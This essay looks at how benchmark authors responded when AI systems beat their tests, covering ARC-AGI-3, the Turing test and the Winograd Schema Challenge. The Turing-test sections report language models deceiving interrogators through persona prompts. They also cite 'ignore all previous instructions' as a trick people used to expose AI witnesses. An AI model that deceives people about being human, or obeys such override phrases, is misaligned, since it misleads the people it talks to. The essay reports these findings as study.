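In its announcement, OpenAI listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and noted in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra. TNW repeated the comparison, then pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the scores are not comparable. Astra was still far ahead in fairer comparisons. On ARC Prize's own setup, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. With hidden reasoning preserved, the nearest comparison is between Astra's 99.9% and the 38.3% that OpenAI measured for Sol.

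ARC Prize loosened its rules by accepting the Provider Adapter. In the spring, it had said in its technical paper that official scores would use no harness, because people can build their own understanding of a game into one. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so the objection applies to it much less. Even so, under the rule as written, ARC Prize could have published 62.7% as Astra's only official score.

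eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that when the test launched, a critic called scaling01 complained that ARC Prize had designed the scoring to produce low scores. The squared formula didn't prevent a high score. But Sol scored about five times as much once it could keep its reasoning, so critics had some reason to think the official scores understated what models could do.

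### The prediction about action efficiency

In its September post, ARC Prize also acknowledged that one of its predictions had failed. Before the launch, it had hypothesized that action efficiency would "remain a dividing line between humans and AI". It expected that an AI system that solved a game might still need substantially more exploration than a person.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize wrote that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" on this measure, and now describes the behavior of leading models as closer to all or nothing. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

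ARC Prize added that its hypothesis remains true of brute force. An example is StochasticGoose, the program that won a 2025 contest on preview versions of the games. In one game it made nearly 350 moves, clicking without effect, before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

ARC Prize does not seem to have published the hypothesis before Astra disproved it. The nearest statement is in its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which reported that action efficiency revealed "a clear divide between human-level and AI-level performance". This was an observation about the preview, not a forecast that the divide would last. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* said that closing the efficiency gap on the first two tests depended on "fundamental science and new ideas". This is more like a forecast, but those tests have no actions to count, and efficiency on them mainly means cost.

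The technical paper does not state the hypothesis, but it penalizes extra actions heavily, as one would expect from people who held that hypothesis. It also contains a partial counterexample, in which Duke's harness solved three public games with about as many actions as people used, although the researchers had built it with those games in mind.

The hypothesis is therefore a later recollection, not a dated forecast. Unlike many of Tetlock's experts, ARC Prize remembered being wrong, which makes its account easier to believe. But it had never said what it would conclude if the dividing line disappeared, so it could admit that the hypothesis had failed without having to change its mind about anything else.

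### Had ARC Prize promised to call this AGI?

In September, ARC Prize reported that Astra had surpassed the human baseline for action efficiency. ARC Prize didn't conclude that Astra was AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Taken literally, though, ARC Prize's statements imply that it is. Its introductory page says that AGI arrives when a system matches human learning efficiency, and *ARC Prize 2025* equates the two measures in the phrase "action efficiency (i.e., learning efficiency)".

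ARC Prize has a good reply. Months before Astra, *ARC-AGI-3* had defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra earned its score on a semi-private set of 55 games, all with fixed rules and definite goals, and learning these efficiently is a small part of being able to learn any skill a human can. ARC Prize gave much the same reason in September, when it wrote that the test did not represent the complexity of the real world. It did not make up the distinction to avoid conceding, because the fuller definition was already on record. But its slogans were careless, and a reader who had seen only those could reasonably feel that ARC Prize had gone back on them.

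Cost is a weaker reason to withhold the label. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they solved it. But ARC Prize had deliberately chosen the number of actions as its single measure of time, computing power and every other resource. When it reported the costs in September, it didn't cite them as a reason to withhold the label.

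ARC Prize was generous on the narrower question of whether Astra had beaten the test. It wrote that Astra "clears this bar", although its written condition covered all the private games and the post gives no results for the 55 that it keeps fully private. The passing score also depended on the Provider Adapter.

### A declared method, or a standard that no result can meet?

ARC Prize's defenders can say it never hid that it intended to keep replacing the test. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes Chollet's December 2024 criterion, that no tasks remain that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and describes the whole series as a way to drive the gap between the two toward zero. The timing also supports the view that ARC Prize didn't invent either later test in reaction to a defeat. It was working on ARC-AGI-2 before o3's results, and it released preview games for ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when ARC-AGI-2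 was still far from solved.

Chollet also expected models to solve ARC-AGI-3. He told the magazine Fast Company, in remarks quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, that scores would rise as they had on ARC-AGI-2, but that it would be harder and more expensive. It was more expensive, but if "harder" meant that models would need longer, he was wrong. According to Push to Talk, no model had reached 90% on ARC-AGI-2 a year after its release, when ARC-AGI-3 was out. Models reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months after its release.

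In 2026 he forecast that AGI would arrive in the early 2030s, around when ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7 appears. That implies he expected systems short of AGI to solve several more versions first, so declining to call Astra AGI was consistent with his forecast. He reportedly moved the date earlier after Astra. That was the right direction, since his test had been solved sooner than he expected, but it is impossible to judge whether he moved it far enough without knowing the new date and his reasons.

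The case against ARC Prize is that it treats a model's failure on its benchmark as strong evidence against AGI, but doesn't treat success as strong evidence for it. Push to Talk quotes a remark that while the benchmark stands unsolved, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". When a model does solve it, ARC Prize starts thinking about a new benchmark. Soon after ARC-AGI-3 appeared, a member of the forum predicted that models would score high, Chollet would say that companies had gamed the test, and he would release ARC-AGI-4. Models did score high. ARC Prize voiced a suspicion similar to the predicted gaming complaint about the earlier tests, but it called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization". ARC-AGI-4 did not yet exist in September, though ARC Prize was already considering its next benchmarks.

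A test can reasonably provide much stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 10% probability to a new model being AGI. She is sure that an AGI would pass the test, and thinks a model that isn't AGI has a 50% chance of passing. If the model fails, her probability falls to zero. If it passes, her probability rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. The rise is modest, but a pass does have to raise her probability somewhat. ARC Prize has never published numbers like these, so each new pass can look to critics as if it counted for nothing. ARC Prize would answer most of their complaint if, before each release, it stated its probability of AGI and how much a pass would raise it.

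### What would end the series?

ARC Prize announced that 2026 would be the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, and that the grand prize would go to the best team even if nobody reached the old threshold of 85%. But the series would stop being a measure of AGI only when Chollet's December 2024 criterion is met. ARC Prize already has most of what it would need to check this. While building ARC-AGI-3, it tried 414 candidate games on 486 people. It could commit to making a similar number of new games, in formats that models have not seen, and giving them to people and the best available model at the same time. If, over a year, the model solved almost every game that people could solve, there would be good grounds for saying that the gap between models and people had closed.

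ARC Prize would first have to decide what "easy for ordinary people" means. A game that two people out of ten can finish is possible for ordinary people, but most don't find it easy. A stricter rule, such as requiring that eight out of ten can finish, would make the criterion easier for AI to meet, because fewer games would count as easy.

The next benchmarks may not measure whether there are still tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Ordinary people cannot easily do AI research or make original discoveries, so a model's failure on a test of those abilities would be little evidence that such tasks remain. ARC Prize would need a new reason to treat the failure as evidence that AGI had not arrived.

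## How did people who had relied on the Turing test respond when language models passed it?

The Turing test is probably the best-known signpost in AI. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 and died in 1954, so when language models passed a standard version of it in 2025, other people had to decide whether the result counted. They had made very different commitments beforehand. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had bet $20,000 in 2002 on a much harder version, which apparently nobody has run. Several people who dismissed the 2025 result are not known to have ever relied on the test.

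### Turing's game and his forecast

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) interpret his paper to mean that the machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than against the man.

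In the same paper, Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine could fulfill this forecast by fooling only 30% of interrogators, whereas a man who was indistinguishable from a woman would fool about half. People have treated 30% as the pass mark, which Temtsin and colleagues call a misinterpretation. On that basis, the organizers of a 2014 contest at the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Temtsin and colleagues also quote Turing as saying in 1952 that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass. The two forecasts are compatible if he meant the earlier one as a halfway stage, though he may have become more cautious.

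Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted" (quoted in Rapaport 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*). He did not tie this prediction to any particular score.

### What Kurzweil and Kapor bet on

Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and if Kurzweil wins, it goes to his own foundation. Turing had left most of the details open, so the two men needed detailed rules. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives them:

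- Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours apiece. A single trial therefore involves 24 hours of interviews.
- Each judge labels every candidate as human or machine, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

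The ranking condition is demanding, because even a fourth person in the computer's place would fail it fairly often if the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random. A full session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third member (or their stand-ins) chooses the judges, who need not be experts.

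Each man also published his reasons. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they learn about bodies, senses and emotions is tacit, so nobody writes it down. A computer that learned from books would lack this knowledge. He concluded that it "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it" by asking what it is like to be human.

Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and scientists to figure out how the brain works. He expected engineers to copy the brain's methods in a machine that would then educate itself by reading all of human literature. He wrote that no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed Turing test without fully human-level intelligence.

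By October 2026 there was no sign that anyone had settled the bet. A copy of its page saved in April 2026 shows no result. Barnett (2020) had asked forecasters on the website Metaculus to predict the outcome in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. That question was still open in October 2025, with the forecast at 85%. The last session is due in 2029, but Kurzweil can call for an earlier one if he finds the money.

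### The experiments of 2025

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran two experiments using the three-party format of Turing's game. They preregistered both, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment had 126 participants, all undergraduates at the University of California San Diego. The second had 158, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

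Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to say which one was human. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, for a total of 1,023 games after exclusions. A typical game contained only eight messages.

Jones and Bergen tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They gave some of the models a persona prompt, with instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The other models were told in a basic prompt that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The basic prompt also included recent news and the instructions that the human participants had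 received.

The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

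The pass mark is 50% because every game has one human and one machine, so interrogators who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine as the human half the time. They would also do so if they were not paying attention, which is why Jones and Bergen included ELIZA. Interrogators spotted ELIZA in 77% of games, so they were evidently trying. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50% in both groups, which means interrogators picked it as the human more often than the real person.

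Without the persona, both models scored significantly below 50% with the undergraduates but not significantly differently from 50% with the Prolific group. GPT-4o was never tested with the persona, so its 21% score is weak evidence of how it compares with GPT-4.5 at its best.

Turing's forecast set a more lenient standard, requiring a machine to fool 30% of interrogators. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met it overall even with the basic prompt, though not among the undergraduates alone. ELIZA did not meet it in either group. If these experiments are the first fair test of the forecast, it came true about 25 years late.

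Turing's condition does not rule out using a persona prompt. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Turing asks whether a computer with "an appropriate programme" could play the game well, and a prompt is one way of programming a language model. Jones and Bergen add that a model with no instructions would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI system. Still, the models did much worse when their prompts did not tell them how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human but may be less able to "figure out what it would take".

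### Fifteen minutes instead of five

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in the journal PNAS, reports the two experiments and a third, also preregistered. In the third, every game lasted the full 15 minutes. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages per game as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56% when the models had the same persona prompt as before, and they picked ELIZA in 17%.

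GPT-5's lower score doesn't show that the extra time helped interrogators, since GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4.5. A better comparison is LLaMa, whose score with Prolific participants and the same kind of prompt fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the 15-minute games, though a drop of that size could be chance. In the earlier experiments, interrogators had also been more accurate against LLaMa in longer games. These are weak hints that time helps, and it would be rash to assume that a model that passes a 15-minute test would also pass the two-hour test in Kurzweil and Kapor's rules.

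Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange or used a trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective.

This last finding should lower Kapor's confidence in his argument, even though he has not lost the bet. He expected a judge to expose a machine by asking about experiences it had never had, because the answers would not be in books. Jones and Bergen suggest that language models can answer such questions easily because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. These were short chats with ordinary people, and Kapor had in mind a smart judge with hours to spare, but the questions he proposed did not reveal the weakness he relied on.

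### The stricter experiment that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues, who published their results two months before Jones and Bergen's preprint, argued that nobody had yet followed Turing's instructions properly. They objected mainly that earlier researchers had stopped the conversations after five minutes and had rarely run the game between a man and a woman, which Turing had used as the standard of comparison.

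They ran both games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with 37 trials of each and no time limit. The interrogators sat in separate rooms so they couldn't see the other players. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from OpenAI, clearly failed. Interrogators identified the computer in 36 of the 37 games between it and a person (97%), but in the games between a man and a woman, they identified the man only 43% of the time.

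Games against the computer averaged about 14 minutes, and games between a man and a woman about 24. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues took this as evidence that a five-minute limit stops people from questioning the players as much as they would like. But they also found that the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator got the answer right.

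Their result does not contradict the later one, because they tested an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, with a very different prompt. They instructed it to use formal language, answer in up to two sentences and frequently make grammatical mistakes. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, giving GPT-4.5 a persona was enough to double its score, so GPT-4-Turbo's persona of a stiff, formal student may have been unconvincing.

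The two teams largely agree on the pass mark. The 43% in the game between a man and a woman was not significantly different from chance, so Temtsin and colleagues accepted 50% as an easier alternative to running that game. They recommended 14 to 23 minutes for a test of that kind. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute experiment falls just inside that range, and both models passed it. Someone who rejected the five-minute result for the reasons Temtsin and colleagues gave would therefore need another reason to reject the 15-minute result.

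### Who accepted the pass?

The clearest change of mind came from a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion with the same title as the preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The reader at first rejected the result and asked for stricter conditions, like those in a Metaculus forecast. They had tried the test online and identified the AI system at once by asking, "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The system answered eight instead of nine and did not change its answer.

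Another reader then quoted Turing's forecast, which specified an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. The first reader had not promised to change their view, but after seeing the original wording they conceded that AI had passed after all, because it seemed fair to let Turing define "Turing test". They kept the stricter version as a test for AGI.

Another participant in the discussion objected that ELIZA would have passed by that definition in 1966. Jones and Bergen's data suggest otherwise, since ELIZA fooled only 23% of interrogators, though that is not far below 30%.

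Jones and Bergen say without hedging that language models have passed. Their preregistration committed them to the 50% mark, but only as a test of whether people could tell the models from humans, and they do not claim that a pass proves intelligence. In the PNAS version, they suggest that the test measures humanlikeness. One of the best clues that a witness was human was that the witness did not know something, and being cleverer does not help a machine pass if it reveals that the witness is a machine.

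### Longer interviews and expert judges

Many objections to the 2025 experiments concerned the length of the chats and the quality of the judges. If Kurzweil or Kapor raised such objections, they could not be inventing an excuse after the fact, because both men agreed in 2002 to two-hour interviews.

Kurzweil has also rejected a claimed pass that would have supported his forecast. He told Science Friday that he had predicted in 1999 that computers would pass the Turing test and reach AGI by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. Before the 2025 result, he said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* that he did not think a test of about 15 minutes was sufficient. He misremembered Turing's figure, which was five minutes, but he had rejected in advance the length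 that Jones and Bergen later used. He doesn't appear to have claimed victory since their experiments.

Kurzweil had written that only a machine with fully human-level intelligence could pass a properly designed Turing test. If he accepted GPT-4.5's results as the pass he bet on, he would have to credit it with such intelligence or give up the claim. He can avoid the choice for now because his rules are much stricter than those of the test GPT-4.5 passed. He will have to choose if a model passes under his rules and still cannot do much of what people can.

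Kapor has no known response to the result.

Traders on a prediction market called *AGI When?* also wanted a harder test. One wrote, apparently about Jones and Bergen's work, that it was "certainly not" a high-quality Turing test. Another understood the market's rules to require AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the human candidates, and interviews lasting hours. The market's title already specified a high-quality test, so the traders could reasonably refuse to count this one.

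It is unclear whether experts would do better. Participants who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were no more accurate than the rest. But Jones and Bergen did not recruit specialists, who would probably think sooner of the odd inputs and tricks associated with accurate answers. Turing said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert about machines, so a test with expert judges would differ from his, though it may measure intelligence better.

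Melanie Mitchell, who questioned how much o3's ARC score showed, is harder to classify. Jones and Bergen cite a 2024 essay of hers to support their claims that no system had yet passed and that the three-party version is harder than a chat with a single witness. By those standards, the 2025 experiments should have interested her. But she has no known response to them, and neither claim is a promise to change her mind.

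### Does the test only measure how easily people are fooled?

In October 2025, researchers met at the Royal Society in London to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. According to Communications of the ACM, they agreed it was time to retire the test, mainly because people are so easily fooled. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life and that Turing's needed a fairly short one.

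This explanation is older than language models. Kay recalled that Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, was shocked at how quickly normal people formed delusions about a simple program. Peter Millican, an Oxford philosopher, acknowledged that deceiving people had "turned out to be much easier than people thought", which somewhat undermined the test.

The complaint about gullibility is much stronger against a chat with one witness than against the three-party version. An interrogator who thinks everyone is human will always be fooled when talking only to a machine. In the three-party version, the same interrogator talks to a machine and a person, knows that only one is human, and has to choose between them. Gullibility then helps the machine only if it also seems more human than the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. They did make some bad choices, such as picking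 ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI system, but far too few to explain the models' scores.

It is fairer to say that the test measures skill at deception. Jones accepts this, calling it "a game about lying for the models". But this was already clear before 2025, because the machine's task in Turing's original game is to make the interrogator choose wrongly.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, told the London meeting that the models "pretty arguably, do pass the Turing Test", but also called them "deeply flawed imitators". Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge professor, said that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some human intellectual operations. These remarks would reinterpret the test only if the speakers had previously said that a pass would show real intelligence. The account of the meeting gives no sign that Marcus, Dillon,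 Hall, Kay or Millican had said so, and it would therefore be unfair to accuse any of them of changing their standard after models met it.

### People who had given up on the test earlier

Some critics had rejected the test as evidence of intelligence before any language model passed it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published his Chinese Room argument, which holds that a machine could pass the test without being intelligent. On a view like his, a machine is about as likely to pass whether or not it is intelligent (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so the 2025 result should hardly change his mind. Other researchers proposed substitutes long before language models did well on the test, including the Winograd test, which consists of short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

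The organizers of the Loebner Prize replaced their condition before anyone had met it. Hugh Loebner founded this annual chatbot contest in 1991, with a grand prize of $100,000 for passing a Turing test in which the jury talked to one candidate at a time. According to Temtsin and colleagues, some chatbots then made considerable progress without showing any capacity for thought, and the organizers changed the requirement to a "Total Turing Test", for which a machine needs a robot body as well as the ability to converse. The chatbots' progress without thought was a good reason for the change, but a contestant who had set out to win the original prize would have been entitled to complain.

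Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also wanted to replace the test before the 2025 experiments. *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023) reports that in June 2023 he argued that ChatGPT had made the test obsolete and called for a new one. He did so earlier than most, but he was still responding to what language models could already do.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether AI has passed "the" Turing test, because there are only various tests like it. He distinguishes between friendly conversation, in which ordinary people readily treat a language model as intelligent, and aggressive probing by experts, who find what is missing. He applies the same distinction to Turing's prediction that people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. He argues that the public already talks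 about these systems as if they think, but that educated opinion has not changed to match. The London meeting supports him about educated opinion, because anyone who spoke of thinking machines there would have been contradicted at once, even though the people in the room had come to celebrate Turing's paper.

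## What did the authors of commonsense tests say when language models solved them?

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, as an alternative to the Turing test. He and his co-authors believed that a machine would need common sense to solve them. In 2019 a language model scored 90%. Several people who had built or promoted the test then wrote a paper announcing its defeat. They concluded that the test was an inadequate measure of common sense and that language models still lacked it.

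### How a Winograd schema works

A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two. The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." People see at once that "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The test gives a program one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and the program has to choose which of the two objects the pronoun refers to.

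Because the sentences come in pairs, a program that always picks the first object will get the "big" sentence right and the "small" one wrong, so it will score 50%, the same as guessing. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association, such as one in which a racecar zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A program could choose the racecar just because "racecar" is associated with "fast". They wanted schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would reliably give the answers.

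They preferred this format to the Turing test partly because it does not reward deception, and a machine cannot use jokes and small talk to avoid the question. They also thought conversations were hard to grade, since two judges might disagree about the same transcript. A schema has one right answer, and a computer can grade it.

### What the authors said a pass would show

Levesque and colleagues wrote that a strong version of their claim "might be" that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly very probably "is thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They thought it best to claim only that the machine is very probably "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people", because defending the strong version would mean taking a philosophical position that Turing had avoided. To pass, a machine would need near-human accuracy, presumably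 close to 100%, on a hidden set of schemas.

The weaker claim is very safe, because a machine that matches people on the test is doing something that takes thought in people, whatever is going on inside it. But Levesque and colleagues also made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. They believed that a system would need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions and much else to pass, and that the most likely way to succeed was to write this knowledge in a formal language for a program to reason with.

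They were unclear about which methods should count. They wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it", but elsewhere in the paper that systems using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, would not conform to "the spirit of the test". The two statements are compatible if a program can acquire world knowledge from statistics, but the paper didn't explain how to tell whether a program had done so.

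Two of them repeated the prediction in 2016, while planning a contest. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz expected that the technology behind a winning system could improve machine translation. They added that a system with the commonsense knowledge to answer the questions "should be capable of supporting a wide range of commonsense reasoning", which would help with planning, diagnosis and understanding stories.

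### From 58% to 90%

The contest took place in July 2016. The first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, many adapted from books. Entrants needed at least 90% to reach the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report on the contest's web page that the best entrant scored 58%, so there was no second round. The organizers canceled a contest planned for 2018 because nobody seemed likely to win, and the sponsor later withdrew the prize.

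Researchers therefore measured progress mainly on a published set of 273 sentences, most of which Ernest Davis of New York University had written. The table gives scores that Kocijan, Davis and colleagues collected in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). The unreleased schemas come from another benchmark, whose 145 test sentences were previously unpublished. BERT, RoBERTa and T5 are language models of that period, and researchers gave several of them extra training (fine-tuning) on similar pronoun problems.

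| System | Fine-tuned on pronoun problems? | Published schemas | Unreleased schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | No | 70.7% | – | – |
| BERT (May 2019) | Yes | 72.5% | 74.7% | – |
| BERT, a later hybrid (2019) | Yes | 75.1% | 89% | – |
| RoBERTa (November 2019) | Yes | 90.1% | 85.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | No | 88.3% | – | 77.7% |
| T5 (2021) | Yes | – | – | 91.3% |
| People | – | 92.1% (on 143 of them) | 96.1% | 94% |

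Whether any of these models met the original condition is debatable. RoBERTa's 90.1% was not close to 100%, and the test sentences had been on the web for years, whereas Levesque and colleagues had specified a hidden set. The best 2019 score on unreleased schemas that Kocijan and colleagues list is 89%, though they left out many models that other researchers had tested on the same benchmark. Despite these grounds for not counting RoBERTa's score as a pass, the "Defeat" paper accepted that AI systems had "largely" overcome the challenge as originally formulated.

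### WinoGrande, the intended replacement

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, who reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, did not think their model had common sense either. In the same work, they introduced WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems. Kocijan and colleagues say the aim was to stop AI developers from claiming to have beaten a benchmark without making real progress.

Paid workers on the website Mechanical Turk wrote the problems. Sakaguchi and colleagues then used an automatic filter to remove those with patterns that gave away the answer. They converted each problem into numbers with RoBERTa and trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. If more than three quarters of the classifiers got a problem right, it became a candidate for removal, since such simple classifiers presumably could not be using common sense. About 12,000 problems remained after repeated rounds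 of filtering.

As a side effect, the filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the surviving problems had lost their twin. Without the twin, nothing guarantees that a shortcut will fail as often as it succeeds. They also identified problems that word association could solve. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves recently.

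Language models came close to the human score of 94% on WinoGrande in about two years. RoBERTa started at 79.1%, and by 2021 a version of T5 had reached 91.3%. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that WinoGrande had postponed human-level scores "only momentarily", and that there had been little progress in commonsense reasoning in the meantime. But the quick rise in scores is not independent evidence of little progress, because someone who thought the models were acquiring common sense would also have expected scores to rise.

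### The authors' account of the defeat

The "Defeat" paper had five authors with unusually close ties to the test. Davis had written most of the schemas, and Leora Morgenstern had helped to develop the challenge and run the contest. Gary Marcus had organized a 2015 workshop on alternatives to the Turing test. As a graduate student, Vid Kocijan had built the BERT model of May 2019, the first system to do much better than chance. Levesque was not a co-author.

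They concede that a system can solve these puzzles without being able to reason with common sense, and that solving them is even weaker evidence of intelligence than of common sense. They had intended the test to be easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate measure of commonsense reasoning, and they say it achieved only the first two aims.

Kocijan and colleagues also name four people who had warned them. In an email of February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that researchers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding. That year, the AI researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve them, and Kocijan later did much of this. In 2015 Dan Weld argued that researchers would game any narrow test. Craig Boutilier asked the most useful question, at a conference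 in 2012, which was whether a system's success would alone convince them that it was intelligent. They don't record their answer. The challenge didn't specify how success should change anyone's beliefs, and a clear yes or no at the time would have done so.

Hofstadter's email is dated and quoted at length, so it counts as a statement made beforehand. The other warnings are reported from memory, but they are easier to believe because they embarrass the people who recall them.

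Kocijan and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that the systems still lacked common sense:

- GPT-3 had failed on a story problem from a 1972 thesis about how children understand stories.
- Systems that answered Winograd schemas correctly apparently could not pick out the correct explanation of the answer.
- Machine translation systems often chose the wrong pronoun when the target language required them to know what "it" referred to.
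- Speech recognition, computer vision and robotics systems still made mistakes that a person would find absurd.

The evidence about explanations is the most relevant because it concerns the same sentences. But Winograd schemas appealed partly because people solve them without noticing that there is anything to work out, so a system that answers correctly without a good explanation isn't necessarily using a trick. The evidence about robots and computer vision is weak because those were different systems, and their mistakes reveal little about what RoBERTa or GPT-3 had learned. All of this evidence predates ChatGPT. The authors first posted the paper in January 2022, and in a revision a year later they moved their surveys of datasets and methods into appendices.

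### Does their explanation hold up?

Critics published some of the test's flaws before language models solved it. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues reported that 37 of the 273 sentences could be answered by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. A model could choose the roof just because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. They also complained that the set was small enough for a lucky guesser to look better than chance. For the 131 sentences in which the two candidates can swap places, they recommended swapping them and checking whether the model's answer also swaps, as it should if the model understands the sentence.

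These flaws explain very little of the final result. RoBERTa got 246 of the 273 sentences right, or 90.1%. Even if those included all 37 of the easy ones, it got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. Luck can raise a score from 50% to 55%, but not to 90%.

The more serious criticism came in 2021, after language models had solved the test. Yanai Elazar and colleagues blamed the high scores on lax scoring, remaining patterns in the data, and "knowledge and reasoning leakage from large training data". When they corrected for these problems, the models' scores dropped significantly. This is the best evidence that the headline scores were too high, but stricter scoring can lower any imperfect score. If a model must get both sentences of a pair right to earn credit, one that is right on 90% of sentences will score between 80% and 90%, depending on whether its mistakes fall in the same pairs, while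 a guesser's score will fall from 50% to 25%. The size of the drop therefore matters less than how far the model still scores above a guesser under the same rules.

Contamination could explain some scores better than others, but it probably doesn't account for the results of 2019. The published schemas were on the web with their answers, and Levesque and colleagues had warned that a schema was Google-proof only if nobody had posted the answers. If models had mainly memorized those answers, they should have done much worse on the unreleased schemas. RoBERTa scored 4.5 points lower there, but with so few sentences, the difference could be chance. The two BERT systems in the table did better on the unreleased schemas than on the published ones, the later one by 14 points.

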